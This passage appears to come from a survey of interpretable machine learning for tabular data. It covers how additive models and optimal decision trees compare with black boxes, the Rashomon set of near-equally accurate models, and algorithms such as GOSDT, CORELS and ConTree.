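Additive models fare better than single trees and logistic regression. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites their study as strong evidence against the trade-off, though limited in the interpretable methods it covers.

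*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares a wider range of interpretable models on 216 datasets, but only with one another, so it cannot measure how much accuracy they lose relative to black boxes. It lists sixteen methods, but only twelve are distinct because four appear in both halves of the study. On the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best, and ordinary linear models did worst. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. A researcher who used linear regression to represent all interpretable models would therefore exaggerate how much accuracy interpretable models lose, especially for numerical outcomes.

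Sometimes an interpretable model of a different form is far more accurate than any of the usual black boxes. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) tests models that multiply curves as well as adding them. On a social mobility dataset, one of these models had a typical error of 7.7, compared with 17.7 for the best of three black boxes. The outcome presumably has a multiplicative pattern that this form captures directly.

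### Tabular foundation models

The strongest black boxes for tables are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. For a new task, the network takes the labelled training rows and the rows to be predicted, and returns predictions without further training. The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) has 220 million parameters and accepts up to a million training rows. Every entry in the top ten of the TabArena benchmark is now either a foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models.

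TabPFN-3.5 has a rating of 1866 and tuned XGBoost has 1352, which implies that TabPFN-3.5 wins about 95% of their comparisons. Prior Labs's TabArena tables don't include an EBM, but the tuned EBM was 154 points behind XGBoost in 2025, so its distance from the best model has almost certainly grown. Subtracting ratings from different years wouldn't give the new distance, because a rating depends on the other models in the table. XGBoost, for example, had a rating of 1446 in the 2025 table.

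The average lead is smaller than that win rate suggests. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN had an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.010 to 0.047.

Relative measures can make a small lead look large. Prior Labs found that two datasets accounted for most of the gap between leading foundation models on one such measure, although the AUC on both was already above 0.997. Raising an AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the remaining error, but the model ranks only one more pair correctly out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative example.

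On one of those datasets, though, which covers bankruptcies among Polish companies, the EBM is less accurate by a margin that would matter to a lender. Its AUC in 2025 was 0.964, which means it ordered about 36 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, while the newest models get fewer than 3 wrong. The lender should also ask how any model can predict bankruptcy almost perfectly, since a flaw in the data, such as an entry made after the bankruptcy, could produce the same score.

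TabArena divides its data at random, so the test cases come from the same places and period as the training cases. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital that was not in the training data or for a later date. Conventional neural networks, after tuning and averaging, still have the highest scores on such data and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best on datasets of up to 100,000 rows. These comparisons are between black boxes, so they don't show how well an EBM would predict for a new hospital.

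### How comparisons mislead

Comparing a strong model of one kind with a weak model of the other can make either interpretable models or black boxes look better than they are. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are inaccurate. Careless data preparation can also skew a comparison. On a dataset of car ratings whose inputs are all categories, Elhadri and colleagues report a score of 0.358 for logistic regression and 0.932 for a single tree. The gap may partly reflect how they coded the categories. Rudin and colleagues call logistic regression hard to beat, but they assume that each category has first been turned into a yes-or-no variable.

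Comparisons with untuned black boxes make interpretable models look more competitive than they are. With default settings, the EBM had a rating of 1202 in TabArena and XGBoost had 1229, which is close to an even match. Tuning the models and averaging several versions of each added 90 points to the EBM's rating and 217 to XGBoost's. A study that used only the default settings could have reported that there was almost no trade-off.

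On small datasets, which model is more accurate can depend on how the data is split. One example is a dataset on the toxicity of 907 chemicals to fish. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, the EBM has a lower error (0.947) than a random forest and two boosted-tree programs, the best of which has an error of 0.980. In TabArena, the same three types of black box have lower errors than the EBM (0.879 for the best of them, 0.898 for the EBM). The TabArena errors varied by about 0.05 from one split to another, more than either gap.

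The TabArena figures above also favour the black boxes slightly, because the "best" column shows the winner on each dataset, picked after the test. A hospital has to choose its model beforehand, and may not choose the one that would have won.

A model can also score well because many of its test cases are easy. Rudin and colleagues cite a black box for in vitro fertilisation whose high AUC came partly from the many obvious cases in the test sample. Clinicians need help with the difficult cases, so the AUC overstated the model's value to them.

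### When people can repair the data

The benchmarks all hold the data fixed. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that building better input variables could improve predictions and change how the algorithms rank. In a real project, people study the first results, find faults in the data, fix them and train again. Rudin argues that this is easier with a model they can read, and that the resulting gains in accuracy can exceed any difference between algorithms.

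Rudin came to this view while working on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, including fires and explosions in manholes. The messy records included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results led the team to correct faults in the dataset and to discover that some of its own assumptions about how the data arose were false. Predictions then improved significantly. The most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful variables that the team had constructed over repeated rounds.

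The project is good evidence that repairing data can matter more than choosing an algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the final model should be interpretable, because no second team worked through the same records using black boxes. Explanations of a black box can also expose faults, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers. A team could also use a readable model to help clean the data and then train boosted trees on the result. A direct test of the claim about whole projects would give two teams the same raw records, restrict one to interpretable models, and compare their predictions on later cases.

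Rudin does see a use for black boxes during development, to find out what accuracy is possible. A builder can tune a black box and an EBM on the same data, then compare them on cases from a later period or another site. If the gap is as small as on the FICO data, accuracy is a poor reason to prefer the black box. If it is as large as on the wing noise data, the EBM is probably missing something, such as a joint effect of three variables, and the builder can try adding it before giving up on an interpretable model.

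## Why do simple models often match complex ones?

An additive model ranked the FICO loan applicants almost as well as the best black box. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) present a much smaller model, a decision tree with seven leaves, that classifies about 72% of those applicants correctly, roughly as many as boosted trees or an eight-layer neural network. They argue that a huge number of different models can fit such data with nearly equal accuracy, so some of them are likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman described this abundance of good models in 2001, but he thought that accurate models usually had to be complex.

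### Breiman's two claims

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) considered predicting an outcome with the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1% of the best one. His illustrative equations included two with no variables in common, so they implied completely different things about which variables mattered. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

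Breiman's other claim, which he called the Occam dilemma, was that accuracy generally requires complex methods. As evidence he compared single trees, built with his own CART algorithm, with random forests on ten datasets. The forests had fewer errors on all ten, including these five:

| Task | Random forest error | Single tree error |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Type of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% |
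| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that the two claims are hard to reconcile, because the more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. She also thinks Breiman tested too narrow a range of simple models. He had in mind linear models, which cannot fit curves, and CART trees, which are built by a quick search that often misses the best tree.

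Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had already objected to Breiman's argument. He reported that models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception.

### The Rashomon set and its size

The Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose loss is close to the lowest in that class:

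R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best small tree misclassifies 28% of applicants and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every small tree that misclassifies at most 29% of them.

The analyst chooses the tolerance. Rudin and colleagues advise making it small enough that the extra loss doesn't matter in practice, for instance well below the difference between training error and test error. Within that limit, a larger tolerance gives people more models to choose from.

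The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the Rashomon set. Their 2021 survey uses an example to show that this share depends on how the analyst counts models. Ten cases lie along a line from 0 to 1, each labelled yes or no. Each rule has a cut-off and predicts yes for every case at or below it and no for the rest. A rule belongs to the set if it gets at most two cases wrong.

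The good cut-offs occupy 40% of the line, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Any two cut-offs that fall between the same neighbouring cases make identical predictions. Ten cases therefore allow only 11 patterns of prediction. Three of these are good enough, so counting patterns instead gives a ratio of 3/11, or about 0.27.

Both figures are correct, but moving the cases further apart around the good cut-offs would raise the first ratio and leave the second at 3/11. In larger problems, adding a copy of an existing variable can change the first kind of ratio even though the copy contains no new information. Counting patterns avoids that distortion, but the count is hard to compute and more sensitive to small changes in the data. Researchers therefore have no agreed measure of how large a Rashomon set is, which matters because the main theoretical argument assumes that the set is "large".

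### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give conditions under which a simple and accurate model must exist, even if nobody has found it. The argument measures the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. With deep and shallow decision trees as the two classes, it runs as follows:

1. The Rashomon set of deep trees is large enough to contain a ball, which is one good tree together with every other tree within a distance δ of it.
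2. Shallow trees approximate deep ones, so every good deep tree has a shallow tree within δ.
3. The tree at the centre of the ball therefore has a shallow tree within δ. That shallow tree is inside the ball, so it belongs to the Rashomon set.

A set that can hold several separate balls contains several simple models. This follows from the first two steps, so the argument depends on whether those steps hold for real data.

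The ball is easy to obtain if the loss is smooth, meaning that the losses of any two models differ by at most K times the distance between them. If K is 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, every model within 0.02 of the best one is in the set. The number of errors is not smooth in this way, because a tiny change in a patient's estimated risk can move it across the cut-off for treatment and turn a correct classification into an error.

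The approximation step is more demanding, because it comes close to assuming the conclusion. In this example the shallow tree has to be within 0.02 of the deep one. A tree with N leaves is constant on each of N pieces, and when functions of this kind approximate a smooth function of d inputs, a standard result guarantees an error that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). Halving this guaranteed error takes 2^d times as many leaves. That is twice as many for one input, 1,024 times as many for ten and about a million times as many for twenty, which would make the tree too large for anyone to read.

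That guarantee has to cover every smooth function, including very complicated ones. If a patient's risk depends mainly on three or four variables, a small tree may approximate it well. A hospital cannot use the theorem to find out whether its own problem is that simple, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend the approximation step partly by noting that a single, deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees exactly, but that tree may be far too large to read.

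### How noise helps simple models

The theorem does not explain why large Rashomon sets should be common. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the cause is noise, meaning randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes because one later changes diet or loses a job.

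The argument begins with the variance of a model's loss. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and someone flips 20% of the recorded outcomes at random. The model's error rate rises to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. The variance of the loss for an error rate p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a sample of 100 patients, the measured error rate of a fixed model would typically be off by 4.4 percentage points instead of 3.

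Noise thus makes training error a worse guide to performance on new patients and gives a flexible model more chance patterns to fit. An analyst who checks models on held-out data will notice this and choose a simpler class of models. Semenova, Chen and colleagues simulated that choice by using held-out performance to set the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as they added noise.

In the last step, they argue that a simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, meaning a larger share of its models are good. They found this pattern on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions, including that some variables are poor predictors. But "good" means close to the best model in the same class, so a class can have a high ratio even if all its models predict badly. For example, a class whose only member predicts that nobody will have a stroke has a ratio of 100%. The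 evidence that a simpler model matches a complex one comes from the held-out data.

Noise also enlarges the Rashomon set when the model class stays the same. Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels at random multiplies the expected difference between two models' error rates by 1 − 2ρ. If ρ is 20%, a model that was 5 percentage points behind the best is now 3 points behind, so it joins the set if the tolerance is 3 points. In experiments on 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels and listed all the good sparse trees each time. On average, the number of trees in the set grew with the noise.

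They concede that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments. Analysts should also have less reason to simplify as datasets grow. With a million patients instead of 100, the typical sampling error in the example falls from 4.4 points to about 0.04, so analysts can detect complicated patterns that a small sample would hide.

Breiman's table partly fits the noise explanation. Diabetes is hard to predict from the available measurements, and the forest beat the single tree by only 1.1 points. Printed letters have almost no randomness in their labels, and the tree made more than three times as many errors as the forest. The glass data fit less well, because the forest made many errors but still beat the tree by 8.4 points.

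### Testing for a large set

Searching for the best simple model can take a lot of computing, so it helps to know in advance whether the search is likely to succeed. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several different algorithms first. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model may exist.

They examined this idea on 38 public datasets, using five algorithms that ranged from logistic regression to random forests. To estimate each Rashomon ratio, they sampled decision trees of depth seven and set the tolerance at five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, the algorithms scored within about five points of one another. Even the large ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, or one tree in 10³⁹.

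The suggested test depends on the reverse inference, that similar scores imply a large set. This inference failed on some datasets, where the algorithms scored alike although the estimated ratio was small. Semenova, Rudin and Parr think their measurements may be partly responsible, because correlated variables can make the ratio look smaller than it should. A five-point tolerance is also generous, since many lenders would reject a simple model that misclassified five more applicants in every hundred.

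The interpretation of the test depends on which algorithms tie. If logistic regression ties with boosted trees, the analyst already has a fairly simple model and needs the theory only as encouragement to look for a simpler one. If only the boosted trees, random forest and neural network tie, they may all have found the same complicated pattern, and the case for a simple alternative is much weaker.

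### When the labels are nearly certain

Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, where the input determines the correct label. For example, a photograph either contains a chair or does not. Very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where labels are mostly of this kind. Rudin adds that these networks have made no progress on many noisy problems. That claim is now too strong, because neural networks lead the benchmarks for tabular data, although often by small margins.

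A simple model can work well even when the data has little noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that almost any method can classify the MNIST images of handwritten digits, because the digits are far apart in the data. But they note that one can easily construct a problem with a tiny Rashomon set by generating the labels from a complicated formula with no randomness.

A post-hoc surrogate learns from a black box's outputs. Unlike many real-world outcomes, these contain no noise, since the same input always produces the same output. A small tree may therefore predict who will repay a loan as well as a neural network does, yet imitate the network poorly. That poor imitation is not evidence that predicting repayment needs a complex model.

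### Listing every good model

Until recently, analysts could only infer that a Rashomon set was large. In 2022, TreeFARMS became the first algorithm to list every good model in a non-trivial class, sparse decision trees. Researchers have since developed algorithms that find many good additive models and scoring systems. When the set is too large to store, these algorithms sample from it or represent it compactly.

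On the COMPAS data, for example, TreeFARMS produced the 1,365 best sparse trees, which people can browse in a viewer called TimberTrek. A criminologist who objects to one tree can look for another that is almost as accurate and makes more sense. With a conventional algorithm, developers would have to turn each objection into a new constraint and train again. With a complete list, they can also easily check every tree against a formal requirement, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as the number of prior offences rises. If none passes, they know that no tree in that class is both accurate enough and compliant.

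A list of good models also shows which variables matter better than a single model does, because good models can rely on different variables. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues measured this reliance on the FICO data by scrambling one variable at a time and recording how much the loss rose. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raised the loss by 18% for boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of available revolving credit in use raised the loss by 3% for boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression.

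An analyst with the whole set can report the lowest and highest importance of each variable across all good models. If the lowest value is close to zero, a model can be accurate without that variable. The range applies only to the class of models in the set, since an additive model might not need a variable that every good tree uses. The range also could not have settled the COMPAS dispute, because the COMPAS model is secret and could use race even if accurate models can ignore it.

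### Equal accuracy, unequal outcomes

When there are many good models, a person's outcome can also depend on which one an institution chooses, a problem researchers call predictive multiplicity. Two models that each misjudge 28% of applicants could disagree on up to 56% of them if they never made the same mistake. If each misjudged only 3%, they could disagree on at most 6%. So the same noise that lets builders choose among simple models also leaves more room for arbitrary decisions.

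*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and traces the arbitrariness to developers' choices. Some choices are deliberate, such as adding a constraint to make a model fairer. Others follow convention. Some are arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, and few applicants would accept the seed as the reason for a refusal.

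Equally accurate models can differ in their explanations as well as their predictions. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that paying off one credit card would be enough for approval, then switch to an equally accurate model that would still reject them. If the original model were interpretable, the applicant could check the advice against it, but they would not be protected from the switch. Interpretability also does not explain why the bank chose one interpretable model over another that would have approved the loan.

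Arbitrariness is not always harmful. If every bank used the same model, they would all refuse the same people. Ganesh and colleagues note that deliberate randomness can reduce this problem.

### Measuring, displaying and choosing

The 2021 survey listed three open problems: how to measure the Rashomon set, how to display it, and how to choose a model from it. For some simple model classes, algorithms can now count the models in the set by listing them, but they have not produced a measure for fairly comparing trees, additive models and neural networks.

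Ganesh and colleagues recently argued that the usual definition of a Rashomon set is too narrow because it fixes the data and the class of models, although developers also decide how to clean the data and which performance measures to use. They proposed that two models belong to the same set if they perform similarly on every measure the developer cares about. This definition is closer to practice, but no algorithm can list every model that could result from every reasonable way of preparing the data. It also lacks a fixed reference point, so with a tolerance of one percentage point, models with error rates of 20% and 21% belong together, as do models with 21% and 22%, but models with 20% and 22% do not.

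Displays work best when the models share a structure. TimberTrek can organise trees because many of them start with the same splits. Researchers have plotted other models as points, positioned by how much each model relies on each variable. Such a plot has one dimension per variable, so people can see only two-dimensional slices or projections of it.

Choosing among models is difficult even with a good display. The model that looks best out of thousands on a held-out sample may just be lucky, so the final choice needs a test on fresh data. Experts can also reject models for reasons that no loss function includes, but two experts may prefer different models, and the applicant's outcome then depends on which expert the bank consulted.

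Averaging many good models would make the choice among them less arbitrary, and Breiman recommended it because it often improves accuracy too. But averaging trees produces a forest that is too complex for people to interpret. Additive models are easier to combine, because the average of several curves for age is another curve for age. The combined model is more stable, though it may use more variables than any of the originals.

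## How are the best small decision trees and rule lists found?

Even if a hospital has good reason to believe that a small, accurate model of stroke risk exists, it may not find it because there are so many candidates. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are about 760 million full decision trees with three levels of questions, and with 100 variables there are about 90 trillion. Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the best tree of a limited size is NP-hard, and for decades people relied on shortcuts that build a reasonable tree quickly. Newer algorithms can find the best tree up to a certain size and prove that it is the best.

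### One model in three forms

The three-rule alternative to COMPAS is a rule list, like the stroke model. The same rules work as a rule set, an unordered collection in which one matching rule is enough for a positive prediction. The set predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

As a decision tree, the model looks like this:

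1. More than three prior offences? If yes, predict arrest. If no, go to 2.
2. Aged 18 to 20? If yes, go to 3. If no, go to 4.
3. Male? If yes, predict arrest. If no, predict no arrest.
4. Aged 21 to 23? If yes, go to 5. If no, predict no arrest.
5. Two or three prior offences? If yes, predict arrest. If no, predict no arrest.

All three versions make the same prediction for every defendant. The list converts easily into a set because all its rules predict an arrest, so their order makes no difference. But order matters in the stroke list, because each line gives a different risk and many patients fit several lines.

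A tree can be rewritten as a list, with one rule for each path to a leaf, and a list can be rewritten as a lopsided tree, but the size may change. Here, a list of three rules and a default became a tree with six leaves. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) cites a proof that rule lists can express more than trees of the same size, where size means the depth of the tree or the number of conditions in the list's longest rule.

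### Why a bad first question stays

CART, the 1984 algorithm that Breiman used for his single trees, is greedy, meaning it makes the best immediate choice at each step. It tries every question on the training cases and keeps the one that leaves the two groups least mixed. It then does the same within each group, and finally prunes branches that add little. It never goes back to change a question nearer the top.

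Suppose a complication occurs in every patient who takes exactly one of two drugs and in no others, and that half of all patients take each drug, independently. Knowing whether a patient takes one of the drugs doesn't help predict the complication, because the rate is 50% either way. Suppose also that a blood test agrees with the outcome 60% of the time. CART will split on the blood test first. If the tree can have only one more level, splitting on either drug won't improve it, so the tree is right for 60% of patients. A tree that split on one drug and then the other would be right for all of them.

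Something similar happens in Monk 2, an artificial dataset in which the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six attributes have their first possible value. Rudin and colleagues compare CART's tree with one from GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for the optimum:

| Algorithm | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.74% | 69.44% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.07% | 73.15% |

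GOSDT's tree is smaller and more accurate than CART's, but it is still poor, since always answering "no" would be right for 67% of the test cases. No small tree can capture the pattern "exactly two of six". CART's tree does badly on Monk 2 both because small trees are wrong for the problem and because the algorithm missed a better one. A builder who has only CART's tree cannot tell these two causes apart.

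### When is a split worth its leaf?

GOSDT minimises the score introduced earlier, which is the training error plus a fixed penalty λ for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, a tree with five leaves and 12% error scores 0.17, which is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.18 for a tree with nine leaves and 9% error.

Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), who developed GOSDT, prove in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* that any split in the best tree that ends in two leaves must cut the error by at least λ. Removing the split would leave one fewer leaf and lower the penalty by λ, so if the error rose by less than λ, the smaller tree would score better and the original would not be the best. With 10,000 patients and λ = 0.01, the split must correct at least 100 predictions.

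The algorithm can often apply this rule before trying any split. If a leaf misclassifies only 80 of the 10,000 patients, even a perfect split would correct too few errors, so the algorithm leaves it unsplit. The rule does not cover splits higher in the tree, because asking about the first drug corrects no predictions by itself but makes the question about the second drug useful.

### Branch and bound

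Exact algorithms avoid building most trees by proving that whole families of them cannot win. This technique, branch and bound, works as follows when λ is 0.01 and the best complete tree so far scores 0.17:

1. Take a partial tree, in which some leaves are final and others are still open to splitting.
2. Calculate a lower bound, a score that no completed version of this tree can beat. To do so, count the errors in the final leaves, assume that the open leaves will end up with no errors, and add λ for each existing leaf.
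3. Compare the bound with the best score. If the partial tree has four leaves and its final leaves misclassify 14% of all patients, the bound is 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18. Discard the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it.
4. If the bound is below 0.17, split an open leaf or make it final, and repeat. A complete tree that scores below 0.17 becomes the new best, which makes it easier to discard others.
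5. Stop when no partial trees remain. The best complete tree is then provably optimal.

A higher lower bound lets the search eliminate more trees. If two patients have identical records but only one had a stroke, any tree must misclassify one of them. GOSDT adds these unavoidable errors to the bound instead of assuming that further splits will remove every error in the open leaves.

The algorithm also saves work by storing and reusing solutions. Asking about diabetes and then smoking leads to the same group of diabetic smokers as asking in the opposite order, so the best way to divide that group is also the same. The 760 million trees in the opening example contain at most 9,921 different groups of patients, so solving each group once is far quicker than scoring every tree. GOSDT identifies each group by its members, so it can also reuse a solution when two quite different series of questions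 select the same patients.

For each group, GOSDT keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best possible score and narrows the gap between them as it searches. If someone stops the program early, the current tree's score differs from the optimum by at most the remaining gap for the whole dataset.

### CORELS and rule lists

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) had already applied branch and bound to rule lists. Its algorithm, CORELS, produced the three-rule list for the Broward County data. CORELS starts from a collection of candidate rules, often hundreds, and extends partial lists one rule at a time. To compute the lower bound for a partial list, it counts the errors made by the rules so far and assumes that later rules will classify everyone else as well as possible.

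Ten rules can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but together they apply to the same people in any order, so the best way to continue the list is also the same. CORELS therefore keeps only the most accurate order it has seen and discards the rest. Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this step. On datasets with thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

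The proof covers only the score on the training data, among lists made from the candidate rules, so another list could be more accurate for new defendants. Angelino and colleagues warn against using these lists to set policy, because the lists do not represent causes or account for the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. But an optimal list shows how well a model of that form can do before anyone tries a black box. On the Broward County data, and on New York police data about which searches would find a weapon, the lists were as accurate as random forests.

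### Smaller trees or more accurate ones?

An optimal tree's advantage over a greedy one depends on whether both have the same size limit. When they do, the optimal tree is usually more accurate. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found an average gap of one to two percentage points, and up to ten points on some datasets.

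If the greedy tree can grow larger, the advantage in accuracy can disappear. Across the 79 yes-or-no datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, greedy trees up to six levels deep predicted about as well as GOSDT's trees, or slightly better. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to train. The smaller size may be worth the longer training time for a doctor who has to follow the tree at the bedside, but probably not for someone who only wants predictions.

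### SPLIT

Babbar and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the wait. They observed that nearly optimal trees tend to make greedy choices close to the leaves, where few questions remain, and depart from them more often near the root. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly only where it matters most. For a tree with five levels of questions, it works like this:

1. Search every combination of questions for the top two levels, scoring each one as if a greedy method will fill in the rest.
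2. Keep the best top section.
3. Discard the greedy lower sections and find the optimal subtree for each group of cases that reaches them.

With these settings, the amount of computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of variables, compared with the fifth power for a full search. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the computation by about 8 instead of 32. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and GOSDT about 1,000, with similar scores on held-out data. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, looks ahead in this way for one split at a time and usually took about a second.

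Babbar and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as negligible and prove that SPLIT never has a worse training score than a comparable greedy method. But SPLIT gives up the proof that its tree is the best one. It can still choose a poor top section if the best tree depends on a pair of questions lower down, like those about the two drugs, because the greedy method will not reveal that pair's value.

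### Hundreds of variables

In 2021 Rudin and colleagues reported that optimal methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes. That limit has moved. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, tested an exact solver called STreeD on five datasets with 230 to 758 yes-or-no variables and between 10,459 and 786,363 cases. They compared it with their own Adaptive STreeD, which gives up the overall guarantee. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and these are the median times:

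| Levels of questions | STreeD | Adaptive STreeD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 98 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 4 | 607 seconds (time limit) | 18 seconds |
| 5 | No tree | 42 seconds |
| 6 | No tree | 95 seconds |
| 7 | No tree | 224 seconds |

Exact search can now handle hundreds of variables, but only if the tree is very shallow. At four levels, STreeD usually ran out of time before proving its tree optimal, and with deeper trees it returned nothing. Even if a solver stores solutions, the number of groups it might have to consider with 500 variables rises from about 166 million at three levels to 41 billion at four.

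Tu and Fan reduce the work in two ways. First, they merge cases that have the same outcome and the same answers to all the questions under consideration, and give the merged case a weight. This does not change the result, and it made STreeD up to 121 times faster. Second, Adaptive STreeD also considers only 20 variables at a time, keeps the ones that the best tree uses, and replaces the others with new candidates. The tree found for each set of 20 can be provably optimal for that set, but the set may leave out variables that the best overall tree needs. In practice the loss was small. For trees of up to four levels, the training accuracy of STreeD and Adaptive STreeD differed by at most 0.1 percentage points in 60 of 75 comparisons. Tu and Fan did not include SPLIT, so their results do not show whether its shortcut or theirs is better.

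Deeper trees do not always predict better. Adaptive STreeD predicted new cases best with three levels on two of the datasets, including COMPAS, four levels on another two, and five on the FICO data. For some problems, then, exact search already reaches the depth that a builder would choose.

### Continuous variables

Most exact solvers accept only yes-or-no variables, so a measurement such as blood pressure has to be converted into a series of questions ("over 120?", "over 121?"), each of which counts as a separate variable. In Tu and Fan's experiments, this turned the 23 variables in the FICO data into 758.

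Using fewer cut-offs saves time but can exclude the best tree. One common shortcut sorts the cases by value and omits any cut-off between two neighbours with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset where this shortcut lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

Another shortcut is to take the cut-offs from a black box. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses a set of boosted trees to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. On the COMPAS and FICO data, this version reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial program for optimal trees.

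Brita, van der Linden and Demirović (2025), in *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound*, avoid the conversion. Their solver, ConTree, considers every cut-off but rules out most of them by comparing neighbours. Suppose the best tree that starts with "over 60?" makes 40 more errors than the best tree found so far. Moving the cut-off past one patient can remove at most one error, so ConTree skips any age cut-off that moves 40 patients or fewer to the other side, because it cannot beat the best tree. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues considered comparisons of this general kind too slow to be practical, but ConTree makes the check very fast by sorting the patients by age.

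ConTree was the first solver to find optimal four-level trees on medium-sized continuous datasets in a reasonable time. With the same size limit, its trees were on average 5% more accurate on new cases than CART's, but only 0.7% more accurate than optimal trees with coarse cut-offs. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching for the best tree rather than from considering every cut-off.

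Stopping ConTree early can leave a worse tree than a greedy method would build, because ConTree finishes optimizing one branch before it starts on the next. In *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026) gave ConTree ten minutes to build five-level trees on each of 16 datasets. It beat the greedy algorithm C4.5 on only half of them, and on a dataset of dry beans its accuracy was 72%, compared with 89% for C4.5.

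Their alternative, CA-ConTree, begins with the greedy choices, then tries trees that depart from them once, then twice, and so on. It beat C4.5 on 13 of the 16 datasets and reached 90% on the bean dataset. Given enough time, it also finds the optimal tree, but Kiossou and colleagues still recommend ConTree for proving that a shallow tree is optimal.

### Constraints on the whole model

A doctor might want a rule list in which the risk falls from each line to the next, so that the patients in most danger come first. The stroke list almost does this, but the risk rises slightly from the fourth line (15.8%) to the fifth (16.0%), and again from the sixth (4.6%) to the last (8.7%).

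Requiring a falling order leaves fewer lists to search but makes the search harder, because the shortcuts work less well. CORELS can reject any list containing a rule that catches very few patients, since removing the rule would improve the score. In a falling list, removing that rule would send its patients to later lines, which could raise the risk there and break the order. The best way to finish a falling list depends on the risk in its latest line as well as on which patients remain, so stored solutions can be reused less often. Chaofan Chen and Rudin developed a separate algorithm for falling lists in 2018, but the 2021 survey still included such constraints among the open problems.

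Constraints are easier to handle when the solver can check them by adding up totals. For example, a solver needs only the counts from each branch to compare how often a tree flags members of two groups. STreeD supports some group fairness requirements, and *Learning Fair Rule Lists* adds fairness constraints to CORELS. For other requirements, a builder can sometimes list all the good trees and check each one, but this takes much more time and memory than finding a single best tree.

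## How are point scores and additive models fitted and kept readable?

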